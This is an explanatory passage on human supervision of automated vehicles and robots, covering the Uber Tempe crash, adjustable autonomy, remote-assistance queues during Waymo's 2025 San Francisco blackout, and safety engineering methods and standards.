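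The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. As a result, only the operator could brake hard in the most urgent situations.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
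| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | Classifies her as a vehicle again | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Still looking down as the car leaves a curve, 74 metres from the point of impact |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Still looking down |
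| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "unknown", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and begins the one-second pause | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left at 63 km/h |

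Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as something new that was standing still, although she was moving across the road. The software also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them.

NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond. The operator had put her phone by the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward it, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. The agency named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

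The operator broke Uber's ban on phones in its cars, but Uber's division of work also relied on her paying constant attention to a machine that seldom needed her. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail, an effect known as automation complacency. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, though supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. Complacency does not fully explain her behaviour, since she had set out with the phone beside her, but Uber should have expected it to make some of its operators stop watching.

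Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second person, who recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the operator and provided the tablet for recording events. Combining the jobs let Uber run more cars, but it removed a person who might have seen Herzberg or reminded the operator to watch the road, and it gave the operator a new reason to look away.

An earlier alert might not have given the operator enough time to stop the car. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software had warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. At full braking, the car would have needed another 2.1 seconds to stop from its speed near the crash site. If she had responded to a hazard alert just as quickly, the alert would have had to sound about five seconds before impact, when the software did not yet predict a collision.

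Automatic braking would probably have done better. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed track, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

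Uber later left Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second pause and put two people in each car again. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles (40 km) an hour.

### Adjustable autonomy and the cost of waiting

During its one-second pause, Uber's software left the decision to a person without telling her. If she did not respond, the software had very little time left to act. A better handover includes a plan for what the machine will do if the person does not respond. Researchers study this problem in work on adjustable autonomy, in which a machine changes how much it decides alone as the situation develops.

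Earlier methods usually relied on a single choice between letting the machine decide for itself and having it ask a person and wait. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) argues that either choice can fail badly when other people depend on the result, because the person may not see the request and the machine may lack the information to decide well. It proposes a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence that specifies who controls the decision at each point and what happens if no answer comes.

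The sequence uses three kinds of step. In step A the machine tries to decide, in step H it passes the decision to a human, and in step D it changes the arrangements with everyone else to get more time, which usually has some downside. In ADAH, for example, the machine tries to decide, announces a delay if it can't, tries again, and finally asks a human.

The team developed the method for Electric Elves, software assistants that helped a research group at the University of Southern California with meetings, meals and presentations. The assistants often had to work out whether a user would reach a meeting on time. The user knew the answer but might not reply, and colleagues would be waiting in the room. An assistant could ask the user, postpone the meeting if it got no reply, and ask again.

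Suppose a hospital robot carrying a blood sample finds its corridor blocked. It can go through another ward, but that ward may be closed because of an infection, and a nurse would know whether it is. The robot loses 1 point for each minute it waits, because the sample deteriorates. If it decides alone, it has a 20% chance of choosing wrongly. If it asks the nurse, her answer is always right. She replies after two minutes 70% of the time, but otherwise she is busy and replies after 40.

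If a wrong choice loses 50 points, a robot that decides alone has an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10 points. A robot that always waits until the nurse answers has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 13.4 points. A robot that waits five minutes and then decides for itself if she hasn't answered does better than both, with an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (5 + 10) = 5.9 points.

The plan can also include a D step. After five minutes without an answer, the robot tells the laboratory that the sample will be late, which adds a penalty of 1 point. The laboratory sends a cooled box, so waiting another ten minutes adds no further penalty. The robot also calls the ward sister, who has a 90% chance of answering correctly in that time. If she doesn't answer, the robot decides. With this step, the expected penalty falls to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (5 + 1 + 0.1 × 10) = 3.5.

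| Strategy | Cost if a wrong choice costs 50 | Cost if a wrong choice costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone (A) | 10 | 100 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely (H) | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Ask, wait five minutes, then decide (HA) | 5.9 | 32.9 |
| Ask, announce a delay, ask someone else, then decide (HDHA) | 3.5 | 6.2 |

When a mistake is ten times as bad, waiting indefinitely becomes better than giving up after five minutes. The right deadline therefore depends on what the robot is carrying and which ward it might enter, so a single time limit for the whole fleet would be wrong for many deliveries.

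Real strategies have more branches, so Scerri and colleagues calculated them with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for finding the actions with the best expected result when outcomes are uncertain. In their experiments, the software made more decisions itself as the penalty for transferring them rose. It also made more decisions itself when the penalty for delay was very low or very high, and left more to people when that penalty was moderate.

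The assistants used the method around the clock for several months and made many thousands of these choices, and the team judged them consistently sensible. A bad choice would usually have meant only a late meeting. Even so, users wanted guarantees that some decisions would always come to them, so the team added fixed constraints that the calculation could not override.

The method also needs a reasonable estimate of how often the machine is wrong, which is hard to get for a foundation-model robot in an unfamiliar room. It works only if there is time to wait, and Uber's car travelled about 19 metres during its one-second pause. For a fast vehicle, the most useful D step is to slow down as soon as the software's estimate of what is ahead becomes uncertain, because that gives both the software and the person more time.

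### Keeping people ready to take over

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Operators can use a crude simulator to learn how a plant generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for diagnosis instead of a fixed response to each fault. The hospital could have its control-room staff dispatch robots by hand for half an hour a week and occasionally practise with the route software switched off.

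None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis exposed people to an automation failure during training, so they offer little evidence of how well such training works. Earlier research had found that people use automation differently if they experienced a failure in training. The harm measured in the experiments may therefore be greater than it would be among people who had practised handling a failure.

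Designers can also try to keep people engaged while the automation is working. Bainbridge says that adding artificial failures to hold their attention is a poor method because operators will stop trusting the system. She also cites an experiment in which computer assistance made results worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

There is better evidence for giving the person a necessary part of the task. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual, partly automated and fully automated versions of a pilot's task. In the partly automated version, the computer found and identified a target and the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. With partial automation, participants responded faster to a monitoring task than with full automation and tracked more accurately than with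 manual control. This agrees with the meta-analysis's recommendation to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovering badly from a failure would have serious consequences.

The usual way to force drivers to stay engaged is a system that detects when they stop paying attention and sounds a warning. After a 2016 crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended better systems to six makers of cars with Level 2 features, which drivers must constantly supervise. Most of the companies replied by describing their plans and existing work. Uber's test cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, so the cameras could not prevent inattention.

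Recent evidence on supervising partially automated cars is less consistent than the laboratory results might suggest. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis undertaken because earlier studies disagreed. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found that workload was about the same as in manual driving. Some also recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road. If workload often stays the same, boredom cannot be the whole reason that drivers stop watching, and making supervision more demanding may not bring their attention back.

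Another approach, adaptive automation, changes the division of work during a task in response to the situation, the person's performance or signs of fatigue. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected harms to designers who fix its type and level in advance. A hospital robot could hand some route choices back to the control room on a quiet night, when the person there has time to make them and needs the practice. However, the software that decides when to hand over work is itself automatic, and somebody has to notice if it starts choosing the wrong moments.

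The time allowed for a person to take over needs to match how quickly a failure becomes dangerous. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically if that is simple and cheap. A person can shut it down if it can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. If such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, well-practised manual responses can give people more time.

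A robot whose route is blocked can wait ten minutes for the control room to answer. A robot rolling backwards down a ramp towards a patient has to brake by itself, and a person can decide afterwards where it should go.

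## Supervising many machines from a distance

A blocked robot can wait ten minutes for the control room, so an operator there has to respond within that time. Whether one operator can do this for the hospital's 200 robots depends on how often each robot needs help, how long each problem takes, and how many robots need help at once. Companies with driverless vehicles have the same problem on public roads, where a car waiting for an answer may be blocking an ambulance.

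### Answering, approving and driving

People help vehicles from a distance by answering queries the vehicles send, approving their plans or driving them. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do.

At Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, staff only respond to requests from the trucks. When a truck meets something like an unusual road closure, it sends a request, and a specialist describes the situation or suggests what to do. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the truck acts on a suggestion only if its software finds a safe way to do so, and if nobody replies, it should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox and Waymo, which run robotaxis, described similar arrangements.

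When a May Mobility vehicle proposes a manoeuvre outside its pre-approved behaviour, a human assistant can accept it or suggest something else. The vehicle's software must then validate the choice. According to May Mobility's reply, the software can reject, adjust or delay it, so either the assistant or the software can stop the manoeuvre.

A remote driver steers and brakes over a wireless link and has the final say over where the vehicle goes, but always reacts to slightly delayed video. The Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h covers about four metres in that time. Tesla told Markey that its staff drive robotaxis remotely only as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and its software then limits them to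 10 mph (16 km/h).

Delay matters less when the person only gives advice, because the vehicle keeps driving itself and can check the advice against what its sensors now detect. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But his office points to an NTSB investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question that its own software could not settle.

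### How many machines one person can handle

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, worked out how many robots one person can operate from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (IE) is how much work the person must do to get it going again. The share of a person's attention that one robot takes up is

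robot attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

The number of robots the person can handle, called the fan-out, is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE = NT / IE + 1

The "+ 1" is the robot the person is dealing with while the others run by themselves. Olsen and Goodrich wrote "effort" because most of the work is mental, and nobody can observe exactly when a person starts thinking about a particular robot. People often use interaction time instead, as Olsen and Wood do in *Fan-out*.

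Suppose a hospital robot runs for ten minutes on average before it needs help, and each problem takes the operator 30 seconds. The fan-out, which is the number of robots one operator can look after, is then 600 / 30 + 1 = 21. For one operator to look after 200 robots, each robot would have to run for nearly 100 minutes between problems, or the operator would have to solve each problem in about three seconds.

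A remotely driven car needs almost constant attention, so one person can operate only about one car at a time. A company that wants far more cars than staff therefore has a strong reason to have its staff respond to the cars' requests for guidance instead of driving them.

The two quantities also affect each other. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions may work alone for longer, but the operator gains nothing if the instructions take too long to write. Effort also rises with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Slower robots would have a longer neglect time because they would take longer to reach the next obstacle, but they would also deliver the drugs later. Even with a skilful operator, 21 robots may do no more work than ten if they all queue for the same two lifts.

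### When every machine asks at once

Neglect time and interaction time are averages, and a person running at full fan-out has no spare time. If a lift failure stops all 21 robots together, each still needs only 30 seconds of attention, but the last one waits ten minutes for its turn. *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) distinguishes this waiting time from the time a robot loses because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help.

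Queues form even without a shared cause, because some requests happen to arrive close together. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one operator, random arrivals and widely varying requests, the average wait is

wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average time per request and ρ is the fraction of the time that the operator is busy. If requests take 30 seconds, an operator who is busy half the time keeps robots waiting 30 seconds on average. One who is busy 90% of the time keeps them waiting four and a half minutes.

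A large shared pool of assistants mostly solves this problem, because when one is busy another is usually free. Waymo works this way, returning each assistant to a general pool after every request. But pooling depends on vehicles needing help at different times. If one event makes hundreds of cars request help at once, they occupy every assistant in the pool.

Suppose 70 assistants each take one minute per request, so together they can handle 4,200 requests an hour. If 4,500 arrive each hour, only 7% more than the assistants can handle, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After three hours, 900 requests are waiting and a new one takes almost 13 minutes to reach an assistant. If the requests also become harder and take 75 seconds each, capacity drops to 3,360 an hour and the backlog grows by 1,140 an hour. A car that waits in a traffic lane may also block other cars, which then send requests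 of their own.

Waymo told Markey in a letter of 17 February 2026, signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles in six cities. That is about 43 vehicles for each assistant. If 3,000 vehicles were on the road and each request took one minute, the assistants could keep up with one request per vehicle every 43 minutes but would fall behind at one every 40.

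Waymo's true margin is probably wider, since some of the fleet is always off the road and Waymo says an interaction typically lasts only seconds. Nobody outside the company can calculate it, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles ask for help.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some of them, the software first sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm its choice. The outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

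SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and that first responders handled at least two of the removals. It also reported that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

SFCTA also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, but it does not explain whether a car that stalled three times counts once or three times. The figure more plausibly counts stalls, because Waymo's entire fleet two months later was only a little over 3,000 vehicles, spread over six cities, and 1,500 separate cars would have been about half of it. However, SFCTA's wording is "robotaxis", so the figure could still mean separate cars.

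Waymo suspended its service, directed its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It said that it had introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy was a fleet-wide software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively".

Two months later, Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers, and that they sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed. If so, most requests are a precaution. But in December some cars stood still because the answers were late, so a car can depend on getting an answer even when it is allowed to reject the advice.

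In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before Waymo had given its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered other possible causes. The outage might have cut the wireless link, or the cars might have rejected everything the assistants suggested. He also suspected poor software for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, a weakness he had seen across the industry. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately, in the order requests arrive, could spend time on cars that were still blocked.

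Smith also questioned whether cars that behave like this belong at Level 4 of the SAE scale. He thinks Level 3 is arguably a better description of a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, while it waits for remote help. It is also doubtful that stopping in a traffic lane counts as a safe state, which is a condition a machine can enter after a fault without endangering anyone.

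Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* later revived a broader criticism that Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles, had made in 2024. "Human drivers don't just drive," he said. "They are the captain of the ship." He asked who takes that role when a computer can only navigate traffic. In the blackout, a human driver could have seen the ambulance behind and mounted the kerb to let it pass. Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars continuously and see a problem only when a car sends a request, so a request about a traffic light may not alert anyone to the ambulance.

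### What the city and Congress learned

On 2 March 2026, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout. Waymo's representatives said the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to calls on the telephone line for first responders, and city officials complained that one response had taken almost an hour. The overload had therefore weakened two control mechanisms at once, because cars could not reach the assistants and firefighters who wanted those cars moved could not quickly reach Waymo.

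Both sides agreed that Waymo relied too much on first responders to remove its vehicles. It told the supervisors that it had adjusted its software, given its hotline staff more training, and set up a system for prioritizing problems. But it declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many vehicles it runs per remote assistant, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. It had already treated the staffing ratio as a trade secret in its letter to Markey. The two totals in that letter give a worldwide average, but they don't show how many assistants were available to San Francisco that Saturday.

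According to the letter, about half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in the United States, where a more senior team deals with collisions, the police and towing. Markey objected to the overseas staff, who need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. On 31 March Markey (2026) asked the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, to investigate remote assistance. His office announced that he would introduce a bill setting standards for the assistants' location and qualifications, delays on the link, and reporting.

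The December failure came from a backlog of requests for help, not from licences or link delays. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for foreign ones, while a request in a backlog can wait for minutes. Of the measures Markey proposed, mandatory reporting is the most relevant to backlogs, provided it covers how often cars request help and how long they wait, both on average and at the worst times.

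### The July jams and the freeway ban

Waymo's cars jammed again on 4 July 2026, after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens got stuck in traffic leaving the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). At one junction, a line of robotaxis stopped behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) quotes a resident who saw a huge line of cars behind the Waymos, with drivers slowly realising that the robotaxis were not going to move.

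Waymo blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures. Traffic lights were not the problem this time, so the incident did not test the update Waymo had made after the blackout. But stopped robotaxis again held up others, as Smith had noticed before. A fix for dark signals does not prevent that, and on the next unusual night robotaxis may stop for another reason that no update covers.

Mayor Daniel Lurie had promoted Waymo's expansion, but after the jams he took the matter to the state, as *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports. On 28 July he backed federal standards proposed by Congressman Kevin Mullin. According to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026), the standards are meant to stop robotaxis from blocking first responders, driving through active crime scenes and causing traffic to back up at junctions.

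California acted for a different reason. Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June over similar failures. The ban will last until the company shows that its corrections work.

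Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It was still giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). By Waymo's own count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That figure does not include incidents in which a car delays an ambulance without hitting anything.

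### Asking less often

In the blackout, cars stopped for confirmation at junctions they could probably have crossed safely. On the freeways, cars drove on where they should have stopped. It is unclear whether any of the freeway cars requested help first, but the two kinds of failure call for opposite design changes. Software that sends fewer requests produces shorter queues but makes more decisions that no person has checked.

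Suppose cars ask for confirmation at 1,000 dark junctions. The cars would have chosen wrongly at five of them, and the assistants catch four of these errors. If each answer takes ten seconds, the fleet loses less than three hours in total to prevent four dangerous crossings, which is clearly worthwhile. If a backlog stretches each wait to ten minutes, preventing the same four crossings leaves cars standing in traffic for a total of 167 hours, with some of them blocking fire engines.

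Cars could reasonably request help less often when the queue for human assistants is long, much as a hospital robot can wait five minutes for a nurse and then decide for itself. But queues are longest in unusual conditions, which the software has encountered least, so this rule would remove the human check when cars are most likely to need it. The check is imperfect, as the school bus showed, so some of the advice cars would lose is bad.

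A company can shorten the queue without giving up the check by putting more assistants on duty, or by having its software send them first to the car that is blocking the others. It can also take vehicles off the road before the queue grows too long. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, calls in more staff, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Each of these measures costs money or reduces the number of rides, and taking cars out of service only helps if they can leave the traffic without assistance.

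Waymo's update after the blackout instead sends information about the outage to the whole fleet, replacing many separate confirmations. This is probably the right choice for dark traffic lights, since a four-way stop is a familiar rule and the cars had already crossed thousands of dark junctions. But Waymo has not published the data needed to judge it. Markey asked how often cars request help and how often a person's answer changes what the car does, and no company told him. Dropping the confirmations adds little risk if assistants almost never change the outcome at a dark junction, but if they change it once in 200 times, a blackout with 7,000 crossings could include dozens of mistakes that a person would have caught.

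When a lift breaks down, the hospital's operator could send one message to all 200 robots instead of answering them one at a time. This would take her a few seconds, and no robot would have to queue for an answer. But if she named the wrong lift in the message, all 200 robots would avoid a working lift and head for the broken one.

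## Finding hazards and showing that safeguards work

An engineer who had anticipated the wrong-lift message could have required a second person to confirm any command to the whole fleet. Engineers try to find such hazards, or possible sources of harm, before a machine goes into service. They then choose safeguards and collect evidence that the safeguards work.

### From a list of hazards to a safer arm

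Engineers usually follow the order of work in ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. They list the hazards and rate each one. Then they remove hazards by design if they can, add guards against those that remain, and warn users about whatever is left.

Suppose the hospital's robots use their arms to hand medicines to patients. The arm could strike a patient's face, trap a nurse's fingers against a drawer, pull out a drip line or drop a glass bottle. The list of hazards should also include foreseeable misuse, such as a child hanging from the arm.

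Engineers rate a hazard by considering how bad the injury could be, how often somebody is within reach, and whether that person could get out of the way. A patient hit in the face could lose an eye. The robot arm is close to a patient for only a small part of its operating time, but someone lying in bed can't step back from it.

The surest way to remove the hazard is to build the robot without an arm. It could open a drawer and let a nurse take the medicine out. If the hospital wants the arm, engineers can make it long enough to reach the bedside table but not the pillow, and fit motors too weak to crush a hand whatever the software commands. They can also slow the arm down, since the energy of a blow rises with the square of the speed. Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter.

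Nobody can fence off a hospital bed, so the guards would be a scanner that stops the arm when a person comes too close and a padded skin that stops it on contact. Warnings come last because they depend on people noticing and obeying them, which a sedated patient can't do.

People also bypass safety guards. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan. Opening the fence around a robot would have cut its power, but he climbed over it, and the robot's arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to turn the robot off. In 1984, an American worker crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal, and the back end of a robot crushed him. He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

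### Setting a target failure rate

A failed scanner looks much like a working one, whereas a fallen fence is easy to notice. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with safeguards like scanners, which depend on electronics or software. Engineers give each safeguard a target for how often it may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that would stop it from acting when somebody needs it.

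ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard, has five performance levels for safeguards, from a to e. The level a safeguard needs depends on how the hazard is rated. If the possible injury is serious, exposure is rare and there is little chance of escape, the safeguard needs level d. If a robot arm worked among patients all day, with the same ratings for injury and escape, its safeguard would need level e.

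Level d allows between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million. The hospital's 200 robots, running continuously, accumulate about 1.75 million hours a year. At level d, a scanner somewhere in the fleet would therefore fail dangerously about once every seven months at worst and once every six years at best. Such a failure hurts someone only if a person gets in the arm's way before staff or a self-test find the fault.

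Meeting the target usually requires reliable parts, a second circuit in case the first fails, and regular self-tests. Suppose one scanner circuit fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, ten times the rate level d allows. Engineers add a second circuit that can also stop the arm on its own, and a daily test that takes the robot out of service if either circuit has failed. If the circuits fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same day is (24 / 100,000)², or about 2.4 such failures per billion hours.

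That looks far better than level d, but some faults disable both circuits at once. If 2% of failures do this, for example because water leaks into the box that holds the circuits, they add one dangerous failure every five million hours. The total failure rate is still within level d, but nearly all of it comes from these shared faults, so adding a third identical circuit in the same box would barely help.

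This arithmetic covers random hardware failures. A programming mistake is present from the first day, and it is in both circuits if they run the same code. Standards deal with such mistakes mainly through rules for specifying, reviewing and testing software. A neural network that recognises people adds a further difficulty, because it can overlook a patient under a white blanket even when the hardware works perfectly. It may repeat that error every time the situation recurs, so a failure rate per hour describes the error poorly.

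### Hazards with no broken part

In failure mode and effects analysis, a traditional method, engineers go through a machine part by part and consider what would happen if each one failed. This can miss accidents in which every part works as intended. In the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's one-second pause before braking worked as its engineers had designed it.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find hazards of this kind. Analysts begin with the outcomes they want to prevent. They then draw the control loops, showing who or what sends commands and what information comes back. Finally, they look for circumstances in which each command would be unsafe. The table lists such circumstances for the command that makes a hospital robot drive.

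| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The robot stays in front of a fire door |
| Somebody gives it when it is dangerous | The robot drives off with a patient's drip line caught on its arm |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot starts before its arm has folded and hits a door frame |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot stops halfway into a lift, and the doors cannot close |

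Analysts then work out how each of these could happen. In a scenario for the second row, a nurse notices the caught line, presses the robot's stop button and begins to free it. The operator in the control room sees that a robot carrying urgent drugs has stopped. Its forward-facing camera shows a clear path, so the operator tells it to resume. The robot drives away and pulls the line out of the patient's vein.

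The button, camera, radio link and motors all worked, and the scanner correctly detected nobody in front of the robot. A part-by-part analysis would cover a broken button or a lost radio signal but could easily miss this case. An analyst using STPA finds it by tracing an unsafe "resume" back to the operator's mistaken belief that nobody is handling the robot. The remedy is a rule that only a person standing at the robot can release a stop that somebody pressed there.

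STPA does not produce a failure rate, so engineers cannot use it to show that a scanner meets level d. It also depends on somebody thinking of situations like the caught drip line, and nobody can think of all of them for a foundation-model robot.

### What failure-free hours prove

Engineers can also run the robots and count dangerous failures. If these occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). A rate high enough to make a clean record unlikely, with a chance of only 5%, satisfies

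e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n hours without a failure. To show that the rate is below one in a million hours, a company needs three million hours without a failure. A thousand robots running continuously would accumulate those hours in 125 days, and the hospital's 200 would take 625. To show that the rate is below one in ten million hours, the better end of level d, the thousand robots would need almost three and a half years. If one failure occurs along the way, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n, and the thousand robots would need 198 days instead of 125 to show a rate below one in a million.

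Uber's cars had made about 50,000 trips on the Tempe route. Even if none of those trips had killed anyone, they would have shown only that the rate was probably below one death in about 17,000 trips.

The formula also applies only if conditions during the test hours resemble those in later operation. Robots that run at night in empty corridors accumulate hours quickly without testing the scanner, because nobody gets in the arm's way. If a person gets in the way once every hundred hours, three million hours contain 30,000 trials of the scanner. If it fails in none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 10,000 trials.

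Engineers can learn more from each hour of testing by creating dangerous situations on purpose. They can push a dummy hand into the robot arm's path thousands of times, or unplug one scanner circuit to check that the other stops the arm. But they can only stage situations they have thought of, and tests in ordinary service are more likely to reveal the rest.

### After a software update

Evidence from a test applies to the software the robots were running at the time. If a company updates a thousand robots every two weeks, each version collects at most 336,000 hours. Even a perfect record then shows only that the rate is below about one in 112,000 hours, a limit nine times too high for level d. A company that updates often can't prove such a low rate just by counting each version's hours.

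To keep using older evidence after an update, a developer has to show that the update doesn't affect the safeguard. This is much easier if the safeguard, such as a scanner that stops a robot arm, has its own computer and unchanged software, which is one reason to build a safety layer that doesn't depend on the machine's main software. But an update elsewhere can still affect how well the safeguard works. If new software moves the arm twice as fast, the scanner has less time to stop it, and the old tests no longer cover the conditions the scanner works in.

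A safety case is a written argument that a machine is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, with evidence for each claim. For the hospital's arm, engineers might claim that it cannot seriously injure a patient, and support this with measurements of its force, calculations for the scanner and staff training records. After an update, they check which claims rest on evidence that is now out of date. They would need to recheck the force measurements if the update changed the arm's speed, but might not if it changed the route planner.

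The manufacturer usually writes the safety case and wants to sell the machine, so it has a motive to look only for evidence that the machine is safe. An independent reviewer can search for hazards that the case leaves out.

### Rules in force in October 2026

According to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, EU legislation defines the health and safety requirements that a machine must meet, and European standards supply most of the technical detail. Manufacturers who follow a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has officially listed for this purpose, are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

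| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots, and complete systems built around them | 2025 edition current |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, except in industrial and medical uses | 2014 edition still current in June 2026, with its replacement in final draft |
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Machines placed on the EU market | Replaced on 20 January 2027 |
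| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | The same, with new provisions on software and autonomy | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | AI systems, with detailed duties for high-risk ones | Detailed duties for AI in machinery to come through the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |

A robot that only carries medicines around a hospital is probably a service robot. Perlo and colleagues cite a 2025 edition of ISO 13482, but in June 2026 ISO listed the new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, as a draft awaiting approval. ISO also has a working draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, meant to set out requirements common to industrial and service robots, and is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance.

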